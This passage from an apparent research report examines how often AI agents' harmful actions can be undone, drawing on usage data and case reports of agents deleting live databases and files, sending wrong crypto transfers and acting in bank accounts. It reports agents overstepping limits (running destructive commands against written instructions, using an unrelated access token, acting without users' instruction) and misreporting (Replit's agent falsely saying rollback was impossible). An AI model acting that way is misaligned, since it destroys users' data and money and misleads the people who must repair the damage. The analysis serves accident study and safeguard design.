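Part of the gap exists because most of the calls agents make only read data. Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 1,209 ordinary recorded runs from two benchmarks, covering tasks such as airline bookings, retail orders and banking. A rule requiring approval for every call that writes data would have paused 1,895 of the 8,761 calls, about 22%. If Anthropic's traffic had a similar mix, irreversible actions would make up nearly 4% of the calls that write data. This estimate is rough at best, because the benchmarks used one older model on set tasks.

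Most of the remaining gap probably comes from frequency of use, which the registry doesn't account for, and from cautious labelling. File edits are surely among the most common calls that change something. Waghmare and Sufi label each tool by the broadest effect it could have, unless a specific rule covers a milder use. For example, a tool that can run any command to change a database is R4 because the change is final by the time the tool returns a result. In their tests, a rollback command issued afterwards undid nothing, but they could restore the row if they had saved its old values beforehand, even when someone had since edited a different row.

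Other tests showed that the labels were too optimistic. An ordinary Git commit is labeled R1 (restorable) because a standard command moves the project back by one commit. But when a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, that command removed the colleague's commit from the project's current history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on the disk. When the agent committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work, undoing the commit restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way. Similarly, in the file and database tests described earlier, restoring an old state erased a colleague's later work. A simple guard helped. It blocked the undo if someone else had committed since the agent did, and left the decision to a person.

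Like the file tests, the Git and database tests don't show how often real recoveries fail. Each scenario used two small, artificial examples, and changes were made one at a time.

Sufi's review of the labels supports the same conclusion. His sample included all 31 tools with the draft label R1 ("someone can restore this exactly"), and he kept that label for only one of them. He moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. By contrast, he kept 30 of the 34 R4 labels in the sample. These ratings are weak evidence because he made them with AI assistance and was rating his own registry. Still, R1 was the label that held up worst, and the reassuring view of software depends on exact restoration being possible. Many of his changes depended on who might have seen the altered state and who could restore it, which a tool's name doesn't show.

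### Agents outside software

Newer data show agents spreading beyond their first users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Growth was fastest among non-developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* puts the increase since August 2025 at 137-fold for non-developers with individual accounts and 189-fold for those in organisations. These multiples start from a very low base. Fewer than 1% of individual users active on either Codex or ChatGPT had used Codex in the previous 28 days.

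The software work agents do is also changing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software (deploying, configuring and monitoring it) rose from 14% to 21%. A change to a running service can reach customers before anyone reverses it, so a growing share of software work may lack the usual protection of being able to undo mistakes in time.

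How closely people supervise agents is disputed. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) examined businesses' use of AI tokens, the units of text that models process, using data from the corporate card company Ramp. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. He concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. The weekly pattern is good evidence that they start it but weaker evidence that they supervise it, because one message sent on a weekday can set off a hundred actions that nobody reads.

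Figures from Anthropic suggest that supervising agents is already difficult there. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is an extreme case, but other companies may face the same difficulty if they use agents more.

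The best evidence on finance is about the supply of tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogues 177,436 public tools that work through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that act on something, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Developers publish these tools in bundles called servers. Servers used mainly for software and IT made up 90% of server downloads, and those for business management, finance and customer service together made up 5%.

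The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This is about 34-fold growth, similar to the 36-fold growth in the total number of public tools over the same months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, highlights a concentration among these servers of cryptocurrency tools, which allow direct and potentially irreversible transfers.

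These figures count tool installations rather than payments, and one installation could lead to no transfers or to thousands. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download figures, and suggests that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. The count also misses payments that agents make through ordinary web pages. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and the catalogue lists a browser tool the same way whether an agent uses it to read the news or to wire money. As such tools spread, the number of payment tool downloads will become a worse measure of payments.

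There is even less data on robots and other machines. Stein gives drone steering, robotic arms and laboratory equipment as examples of what agents' tools can control. Anthropic names business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce as the main uses of agents outside coding, each making up at most a few percent of calls, and does not list machinery. But some customers do use Claude for physical tasks, or at least simulate them, as the sodium containers example shows.

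### From exposure to danger

These studies measure exposure, the amount of activity in which an accident could have happened. They support the view that most of what agents do is still in software and that most individual calls are easy to reverse. But even a low risk per call adds up over a whole session. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, each prompt set off about 10 actions and a typical session had about four prompts, or about 40 actions in total. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 27% of such sessions would contain at least one irreversible action. The real figure is probably lower because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain sessions. The 0.8% rate also comes from API data and may not apply to Claude Code.

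An irreversible action can be harmless, as most emails to customers are. The danger depends on how many of the 8,000 calls were mistakes, and Anthropic's figures are consistent with 8 mistakes or with 400.

The closest thing to a measure of harm comes from Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each session from 0, for a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all of its source code. Among flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action graded 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under automated review. Anthropic does not say what share of all sessions it flagged, so readers cannot convert these percentages into a rate per action. The scale also combines the size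 of a harm with its permanence. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, even though a company with a good backup may lose nothing.

The 0.8% is also not an upper limit on permanent damage, because people sometimes fail to undo actions that looked reversible. If about a fifth of the sampled calls changed something, as in Waghmare and Sufi's replay, then about 200,000 of them made changes that Claude judged reversible. If one in every 1,000 calls of either kind were a harmful mistake, the irreversible calls would cause 8 lasting harms. The reversible calls would cause about 200 harmful mistakes, and people would have to undo 96% of those to leave only 8 lasting harms from that group too.

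## Case reports from software: what was recovered and how

A detailed account of one accident can show how the recovery happened. Sometimes somebody had arranged it beforehand, and sometimes it depended on a copy that the victim didn't know existed. News reports can't show what share of reversible mistakes people actually reverse, since hardly anyone writes publicly about a file they restored in two minutes. Usage data can't show this either.

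### Recovery by means already in place

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's live database. Replit's product keeps "checkpoints", saved states to which a user can return, and its spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, credits them with reversing the deletion, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026). SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, who had publicly criticised the product, also said that he got his data back, so the recovery is better supported than in most of these cases.

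The main threat to the recovery was the agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible. Purvis says the agent hallucinated this (stated it confidently with no basis), while Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, repeats Lemkin's charge that it tried to cover up the deletion. Replit says it now makes the agent search the company's documentation to give users more accurate information. That should help with questions about rollback, but users still have to rely on an agent's account of damage it has just done.

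William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of his constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, published in November 2026, describes the deletion in its headline but reports that he later recovered the files through Dropbox, which stores copies of users' files online. The story relies on Baude's own account, which he shared as a warning to others.

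### Recovery that depended on the host

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how an AI agent deleted the company's live database. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was working in "staging", a test copy of the company's systems, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command, which deleted the volume and the live database on it in nine seconds.

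Several barriers had failed by then. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything. Railway's system didn't require confirmation. The agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and it ran one anyway. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, though this one fits the sequence of events.

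Reports differ on when this happened and how long it lasted. In a post that Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) shows with a date of 25 April, Crane wrote that it happened "yesterday afternoon" and later referred to a Friday, so the deletion was on Friday 24 April 2026. The 30-hour figure comes from the same post, where Crane used it for the time he had spent waiting for Railway to say whether recovery was possible. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* instead describes a 30-hour outage. By the time Crane wrote, his customers were working again from a three-month-old backup, with large gaps in their records. The software may therefore have been down for less than 30 hours, but three months of data were missing until Railway recovered them. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

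The recovery was probably complete. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data was recovered "apparently in full". Railway had an interest in saying so, but Crane, who had been publicly attacking the company and had contacted lawyers, welcomed the news without mentioning any gaps. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists "significant data loss", which was true on the Saturday but seems to have been reversed by the Monday.

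PocketOS's weekend also shows what would have happened if Railway had not recovered the data. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still charging some newer customers who were missing from the database restored from a three-month-old backup, and he expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix. Without Railway's copy, PocketOS would probably have survived, but with a patchy record of those three months and a great deal of manual work. If it had also lacked the older backup, it might have had only the payment records and emails.

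### How much of the PocketOS recovery was luck

Crane believed the backups were gone because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them "look unavailable" to the customer, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, whether or not the customer has set up backups. He doesn't say outright which copy Railway used for the recovery. PocketOS could not reach either one without Railway's help, so the deletion failed one of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration, that the actor can write the old state back alone.

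Less than two weeks earlier, another Railway customer got a very different answer. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum dated 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong volume with the same command and asked for any copy the company might have. An employee replied that the command "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period". The customer didn't mention an AI agent, but the command works the same way for a person. If Railway held off-site copies of every customer's data, it may have been able to help this customer too. The copies may have had some limitation that Railway didn't explain, or the company and the customer may have settled the matter elsewhere later. Crane may also have got his data back because his post was widely read and the other customer's was not. Nobody outside Railway can tell which explanation is right, and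 that uncertainty is a reason not to assume the next victim would recover their data as PocketOS did.

Railway then changed its system so that recovery would depend less on luck. It already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but deletion commands sent directly by a program took effect immediately. The company extended the delay to those commands and to the deletion of backups. If an agent sent the same command today, the customer could undo it without asking anyone.

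However, the safeguard covers only one way of destroying a database. A few weeks later, docrocket-mad (2026), in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked Railway for the same help after a command run inside the database had deleted a business's bookings, customers and financial records. The reply was that Railway protects against the deletion of a volume but can't reverse commands run inside a database. The volume was intact but had no tables left in it. The customer had saved a copy of the remaining files and was trying to rebuild the data from the database's journal of past operations. This post doesn't mention an agent either, but an agent that had emptied the PocketOS database from the inside, which is just as easy, would have left Crane in the same position.

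The same customer complained that Railway's account of the PocketOS rescue had "arguably created the impression that Railway protects against more than it does". The complaint is a small but direct example of how a repaired accident can mislead people. It does not prove that anyone took less care as a result, because the customer made it after the data was gone.

In May, danniel-porto (2026) mistakenly reported, in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, that Railway's own agent had erased a database while looking into a crash. According to the reply, the screenshots marked both the deletion and the replacement volume as "Discarded". Under Railway's safer design, the agent can only queue destructive changes, and nothing happens until a person applies them. The agent had still proposed wiping a live database whose owner had no backup, so this was a harmful attempt that a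 barrier stopped (a low *b*, in the earlier notation). Had the barrier failed, Railway's new 48-hour delay should still have let the customer undo the deletion.

Outside help also saved the family photographs of a venture capitalist named Davidov. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, an agent meant to clear out temporary files deleted a folder of more than 15,000 photos, including wedding pictures, with a command that bypasses the computer's Trash. Standard recovery tools failed, but Apple's support staff then helped him restore the files from iCloud. This too is one man's account. If the help had failed, he could not have retaken the wedding photos, whereas a company can reconstruct bookings like those in the PocketOS case from emails.

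### Losses, and one doubtful case

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detail. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror (a second copy) of the project. The existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script left the junctions in place but followed them into the working project and deleted the files there.

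The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, about 540 files a second, of which 7,332 were in the old mirror, as intended. Users of coding agents increasingly supervise by watching and interrupting, but these deletions happened too fast for that. The script had finished by the time the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. The agent reported the damage promptly and honestly, although the files apparently could not be restored. In the Replit case, the data was recoverable, but the agent gave false information about it.

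The script also damaged the folder inside the project where Git keeps the version history. With that history intact, recovery should have been easy. The developer admitted to having no up-to-date copy on a remote server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says the file history was unrecoverable.

The evidence for all this is thin because the reports all rely on one person's Reddit post, which that person has since deleted. SC Media UK took the story from TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, which took it from the post. Antipov also relies on the post and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The mechanism is specific and plausible, and the numbers are consistent, so the story is less likely to be invented, but it may still be exaggerated.

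Other reports describe agents destroying the means of recovery along with the data. Ferreira, in *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, blames one such deletion partly on the developer, who had given the agent very broad permissions. Agents can also cause damage while trying to undo a mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it to correct an earlier error. Abdelwahab writes that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse.

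The best-known loss of the autumn may not have involved an agent. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, from unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to its server. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, repeats the sources' claim that many hundreds of days of work were lost. TV4, the broadcaster, moved the premiere from November to 2027. But Gil reports that TV4 also told Aftonbladet it had investigated and found "the human factor" at Mastiff to blame, "not AI". Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, also reports the denial.

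TV4's account is better evidence than sources nobody can question, because TV4 is a named broadcaster that claims to have investigated. But it did not run the server, and "the human factor" might be a polite way of saying that an employee gave an agent too much access. A count of agent accidents should leave this one out or mark it as disputed.

The case is still useful for understanding recovery, because both versions give the same account of how the material was lost for good. Mia Lindqvist, TV4's programme director, said that "the big problem is that their backup didn't work". The season was saved because editors can cut the programmes again from the raw footage. If the footage had been on the same server as the edit, the producers would have had to film the season again or cancel it.

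### Restored systems and lost hours

Recovering data doesn't give people back the time they spent without it. In December 2025, a spending tracker for customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro make changes and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working in.

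Amazon disputed the emphasis in a published reply. It attributed the interruption to user error, a misconfigured role that gave broader access than intended, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said no customers had contacted it about the interruption, and that it had since added safeguards such as mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

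These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon's explanation concerns *b*, the barriers that should have stopped a harmful action, while the newspaper's sources were describing *a*, the agent's choice to attempt it. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but Amazon's reply doesn't settle whether a person would have chosen to. Amazon is a better source than outsiders on how its permissions were set, but it also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that would apply to any tool.

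The AWS outage seems to have done little harm because most companies can wait half a day to look at their cloud bill, not because of the recovery. PocketOS's customers needed their data on a Saturday morning, when clerks had people waiting, and getting it back on Monday was too late to help them. A recovery rate based on restored databases would count both cases as complete successes. It would still have been 100% if rebuilding the AWS environment had taken a week instead of 13 hours.

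### Disclosure has no rollback

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

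Nobody can roll back a breach like this one, or any other disclosure. Here the other party was a known company, which could delete whatever its agent had collected. That is much better than a thief having the data, but the data's owner has to trust the company to find and delete every copy.

A breach is also harder to notice than a deletion. Lemkin, Crane and Baude knew something was wrong because their data was gone. A breach leaves the data in place and the system working normally, so months can pass before anyone looks. Breaches are therefore likely to be underrepresented among the software accidents people hear about. Since deletions can often be reversed and breaches usually can't, the known accidents probably look more benign than the full set.

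### Designed safety and luck

The cases sort differently if one asks who had arranged the recovery, and what would have remained if it had failed.

| What was deleted | What brought it back | Arranged for mistakes like this? | What would have remained otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr's database | Replit's checkpoints | Yes | Any copies SaaStr kept elsewhere |
| Baude's notes | Dropbox | In part, as a general file service | What he could rewrite from memory |
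| PocketOS's database | A copy held by Railway | No, the customer could not reach it | An old backup, payment records and emails |
| Davidov's photos | iCloud, with Apple's help | In part, but he needed support staff | Any prints or copies relatives had |
| The developer's project | Nothing reported | No | An outdated remote copy, at best |
| The television edit (agent's role disputed) | Raw footage, after the backup failed | No, it was source material | Nothing, short of filming again |

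Only the first of these recoveries clearly relied on a safeguard designed for the purpose. Someone had expected an agent or its user to break things, kept saved states where the agent's command did not destroy them, and given the user a way to restore them. Even then, the user had to ignore what the agent told him. The other recoveries depended to some degree on a copy kept for another purpose or on a company's willingness to help.

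The difference matters when estimating *r*, the recovery rate. Suppose two companies each report ten deletions and nine recoveries. The first recovered all nine from snapshots that its staff test every month, and the second from copies that its hosting company happened to hold. Both have a recovery rate of 90%, but only the first has much reason to expect the same rate next year. The second company's rate could fall to zero if the host changed its storage policy, or if an agent used a different command, as the customer who lost the contents of a database found.

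Whether the data was recovered is also very weak evidence of how good the agent's decision was. PocketOS's agent mistook a live volume for a test one, Claude Code's script treated links to the live project as part of an old mirror, and Claude Opus 5 mistook a home directory for a temporary backup. In each case the agent destroyed something without checking what it was. PocketOS got its data back and the developer with the mirror apparently did not, because of who held a copy. Agents could also act on unchecked assumptions when handling payments, though we can't tell from three notorious cases how common this fault is.

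Companies can do a good deal to make recovery depend less on luck. IT Brew describes a "rewind" product from the security company Rubrik that takes snapshots of the systems agents work on. It also reports a consultant's advice to have a fixed script make critical changes after saving the original state in an "undo file". Both would have helped with most of the deletions above, if the agent could not also delete the snapshots or the undo file. Rubrik's head of AI, Devvret Rishi, warns that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's "four walls of control" are harder to undo.

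## Case reports from finance and the physical world

A handful of reports from 2025 and 2026 describe language models handling real money. Reports of them running machinery are rarer, and the best record in the physical world is from a different kind of AI, the software that drives Waymo's taxis. Before comparing any of these cases with deleted databases, we have to separate errors from losses that are a normal risk of the task, since an agent told to trade can lose money without doing anything wrong.

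### Bad bets, wrong transfers and unauthorised actions

In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six language models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, all six worked from the same prompts for just over two weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances: $12,231 for Qwen3 MAX, $10,489 for DeepSeek, $5,799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $5,445 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $4,208 for Grok and $4,126 for GPT-5. Together the models lost about $17,700 of their $60,000.

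Nobody can reverse those losses, but they aren't accidents in the sense that matters here, because the organisers asked the models to trade. The results may not even show poor judgement. In *Zero alpha*, Ross simulated a strategy that traded at random and found that none of the models did anything better than random. With one short run per model, the contest is weak evidence of trading skill and almost no evidence of whether an agent would go beyond its instructions. Errors in finance may also be harder to count than errors in software, because a mistaken trade looks like any other losing trade, whereas a missing database is obviously a mistake.

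The AI agent Lobstar Wilde provides a clearer case of an error. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave the agent a wallet holding $50,000 in cryptocurrency and an X account, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent about 5% of the supply. According to SolanaFloor, the agent began sending small amounts of the token to people who asked for help. When a user claimed that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed money for treatment, the agent tried to send him roughly $300 worth but instead sent its entire holding of about 53 million tokens.

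Reports differ on the size of the loss. ForkLog values the tokens at about $250,000, and Cointelegraph's *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Sends $442K to Beggar* at $441,788. Both are paper values. The recipient sold part of the holding for about $40,000, and selling the rest at once would probably have pushed the price down. The tokens had also been a gift, so Pash lost less than either figure suggests. The token's price then rose by nearly 190%. Its holders therefore gained from the publicity, which is a reason for some caution about the more colourful parts of the story. The agent's intention can't be verified from the blockchain, which records only the transfer.

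If the account is right, the agent sent between 800 and 1,400 times what it intended, depending on the valuation. It apparently didn't check the amount in the order against the amount it had decided on. The PocketOS agent also acted without checking, but PocketOS's hosting company had a copy of the data. Lobstar Wilde's tokens went to a stranger who could keep them.

The most worrying reports are about ordinary bank accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October 2026 that banks had detected personal AI agents operating in customers' accounts. Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, adds that sources at several banks described agents acting independently of their users' instructions. If so, these agents exceeded their authority with other people's money, which neither Alpha Arena nor Lobstar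 Wilde clearly shows an agent doing.

Bank sources are good evidence that agents are present, because banks can see how an account is being used. They are weaker evidence that the agents acted alone, because a bank normally can't see what the customer asked the agent to do, and a customer who regrets a transfer has a reason to blame the agent. Settling the question would require comparing the bank's records with the agent's own logs.

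### Who can reverse a payment or a trade

How much an agent's payment error costs depends largely on how the agent paid. The usual US rules differ a great deal between methods.

| Payment or trade | Who can undo it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card payment | The shop, by cancelling or refunding it, or the card issuer after a dispute | Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, customers have 60 days from the first bill that shows an error |
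| Automated bank payment (ACH), such as wages | The sender, if the payment was a duplicate or had the wrong amount or recipient | Five banking days after settlement |
| Wire transfer | The receiving bank, if it agrees | No general right to reverse it once the bank has accepted it |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | The recipient, by sending the money back | None, since nobody can compel it through the payment system |
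| Share trade | The exchange, if the price was clearly wrong | A trader usually has 30 minutes to ask |

A right to reverse a payment doesn't guarantee that the money comes back. If an agent pays the wrong supplier by ACH and the supplier empties the account the next day, there may be nothing left to recover. The rule for share trades covers fewer mistakes than it appears to, because in practice exchanges test how far the price was from the market. If an agent buys 10,000 shares at a normal price when it meant to buy 100, the trade stands, and the agent can sell the extra 9,900 only at whatever price the market then offers.

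Whether consumers can get back money that an agent has sent depends largely on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. Thoelcke (2026), in *Banks Say You Authorized It*, explains that federal rules protect people whose money someone steals, but that banks can escape liability when a scammer persuades the victim to send it. An agent's payment does not fit clearly into either category. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A customer who gives an agent a password has arguably given it this kind of access, though an agent is not obviously a "person". Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections murky.

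Banks have an interest in using their contracts to settle who bears the losses AI agents cause. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers who give agents access to their accounts. The rate at which customers recover lost payments therefore depends partly on legal choices, and a regulator could raise it without anyone improving an agent or a payment system.

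However, that would differ from restoring a file, which leaves nobody with a loss. When a bank reimburses a customer for a payment that went to a thief, the bank loses the money instead. A study that counted reimbursed customers as recoveries would show a high recovery rate even if nobody ever got a dollar back from the recipients. The bank's loss should still count in judging how dangerous agents are.

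### How a software fault becomes a trading loss

An agent can also cause financial losses without access to a wallet, by writing or installing code for a trading system. The best-documented case of losses from faulty trading code predates AI agents. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, released faulty software and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, traces what happened.

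Knight was installing new code on eight servers that passed customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one of them, which still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order, that had once turned on the old program. When orders carrying the flag reached the server the technician had missed that morning, they started the old program.

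The old program split each customer's order into smaller ones. It originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere and didn't retest the program. Now the program kept sending orders without stopping, and it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

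In one attempt to fix the fault while the system was still trading, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running the old program too, which multiplied the bad trades. Going back to the last version is normally one of the safest things a programmer can do, but in this case the last version was the dangerous one.

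Even a perfect rollback would only have stopped new orders, because every completed trade involved another party. Knight's trading moved the price of 37 stocks by more than 10%, but under the rules at the time, when an error affected 20 or more stocks, the exchanges could cancel only trades at least 30% away from the reference price, so most of the trades stood. Other investors had also bought and sold at the distorted prices, some to their advantage and some not, and nobody could sort that out afterwards. In terms of the recovery conditions set out earlier, Knight could write back the state of its own software but not the state of the market.

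A much smaller case from February 2026 did involve AI-written code. Moonwell, a service that lends cryptocurrency against collateral, changed how it looked up the price of a token called cbETH. The new code read the price in ether, another cryptocurrency, but treated the number as dollars, so Moonwell valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Users could repay about a dollar of someone's debt and take collateral worth thousands. Traders Union's *Claude Opus 4.6 linked to $1.78 mln crypto exploit* puts the damage at $1.78 million and repeats another outlet's report that Claude had generated or edited part of the code.

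A programmer could correct that line of code in a minute. Moonwell quickly cut the amount that users could borrow to almost nothing, but some of the losses had already occurred. The report doesn't establish that the model, rather than a person, introduced the error, and the change went live under a governance proposal, so people could have rejected it. Still, a mistake that would have been trivial in a test environment had permanent effects in a financial one.

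These cases also bear on how well usage data separate safe work from dangerous work. Anthropic's study would presumably classify an agent's edit to a price formula as software engineering, and Claude might well judge the edit reversible. That judgment would be correct, but the loans that other people take out while the wrong formula is running can't be reversed, and they don't appear among the agent's tool calls.

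The financial errors somewhat resemble the software ones. Lobstar Wilde got an amount wrong and Moonwell's code got a unit wrong, apparently because an assumption went unchecked, as in several of the deletions. But most human mistakes also involve acting on an unchecked assumption, as Knight did when it believed its old program was inactive. The resemblance is weak evidence that the same weakness in a model causes errors in both settings, but it is a reason to investigate. Running the same model on matched tasks in both settings would provide stronger evidence.

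### Waymo as a physical domain with its own record

Waymo operates driverless taxis in US cities. Its record is useful because people can't undo an injury, so they have had to judge Waymo by the number of injuries per mile its cars have driven. The record isn't evidence of how coding agents behave, because Waymo's driving system is not a language-model agent that someone has given tools and written instructions.

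Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. At those rates, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. For crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, the reduction was 95%, or roughly 3 crashes instead of 58. These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

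Waymo has to report almost every contact to federal regulators, while people often don't report crashes to the police. The company therefore raised the human crash rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes going unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The study counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, not just those with injuries, which may explain some of the difference from Waymo's 82%. In Austin,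 one of the four cities studied, Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

Waymo's safety record applies to the roads on which the company built it. Analysts have pointed out that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). More importantly, Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% figure does not measure the safety of the freeway trips that Waymo began offering passengers in California in November 2025.

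In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service over problems in construction zones. The following month it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo changed its system and began restoring freeway rides in late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

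California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere but kept carrying passengers on city streets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's statement that the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

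The excellent safety record and the ban concern different roads, so they don't contradict each other. Predicting freeway safety from the city record would have required assuming that the hazards were similar, but the cars turned out to handle freeway work zones badly.

The ban is also an example of a regulator acting on near misses, as people who see accidents as early warnings would like. The regulator's inference was much easier than treating software accidents as a warning about cranes. A car that drives into an empty work zone fails in the same way as one that hits a worker there, and the difference is whether anyone was in its path. Nobody has published an estimate of how many such incursions to expect per injury, but the DMV didn't need one to conclude that the earlier fix had failed.

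Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's numbers may not give a full picture, because its software and vehicles keep changing. A car on the road today may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. This caution applies even more to language models, because developers replace them every few months.

### Language models running robots and laboratory equipment

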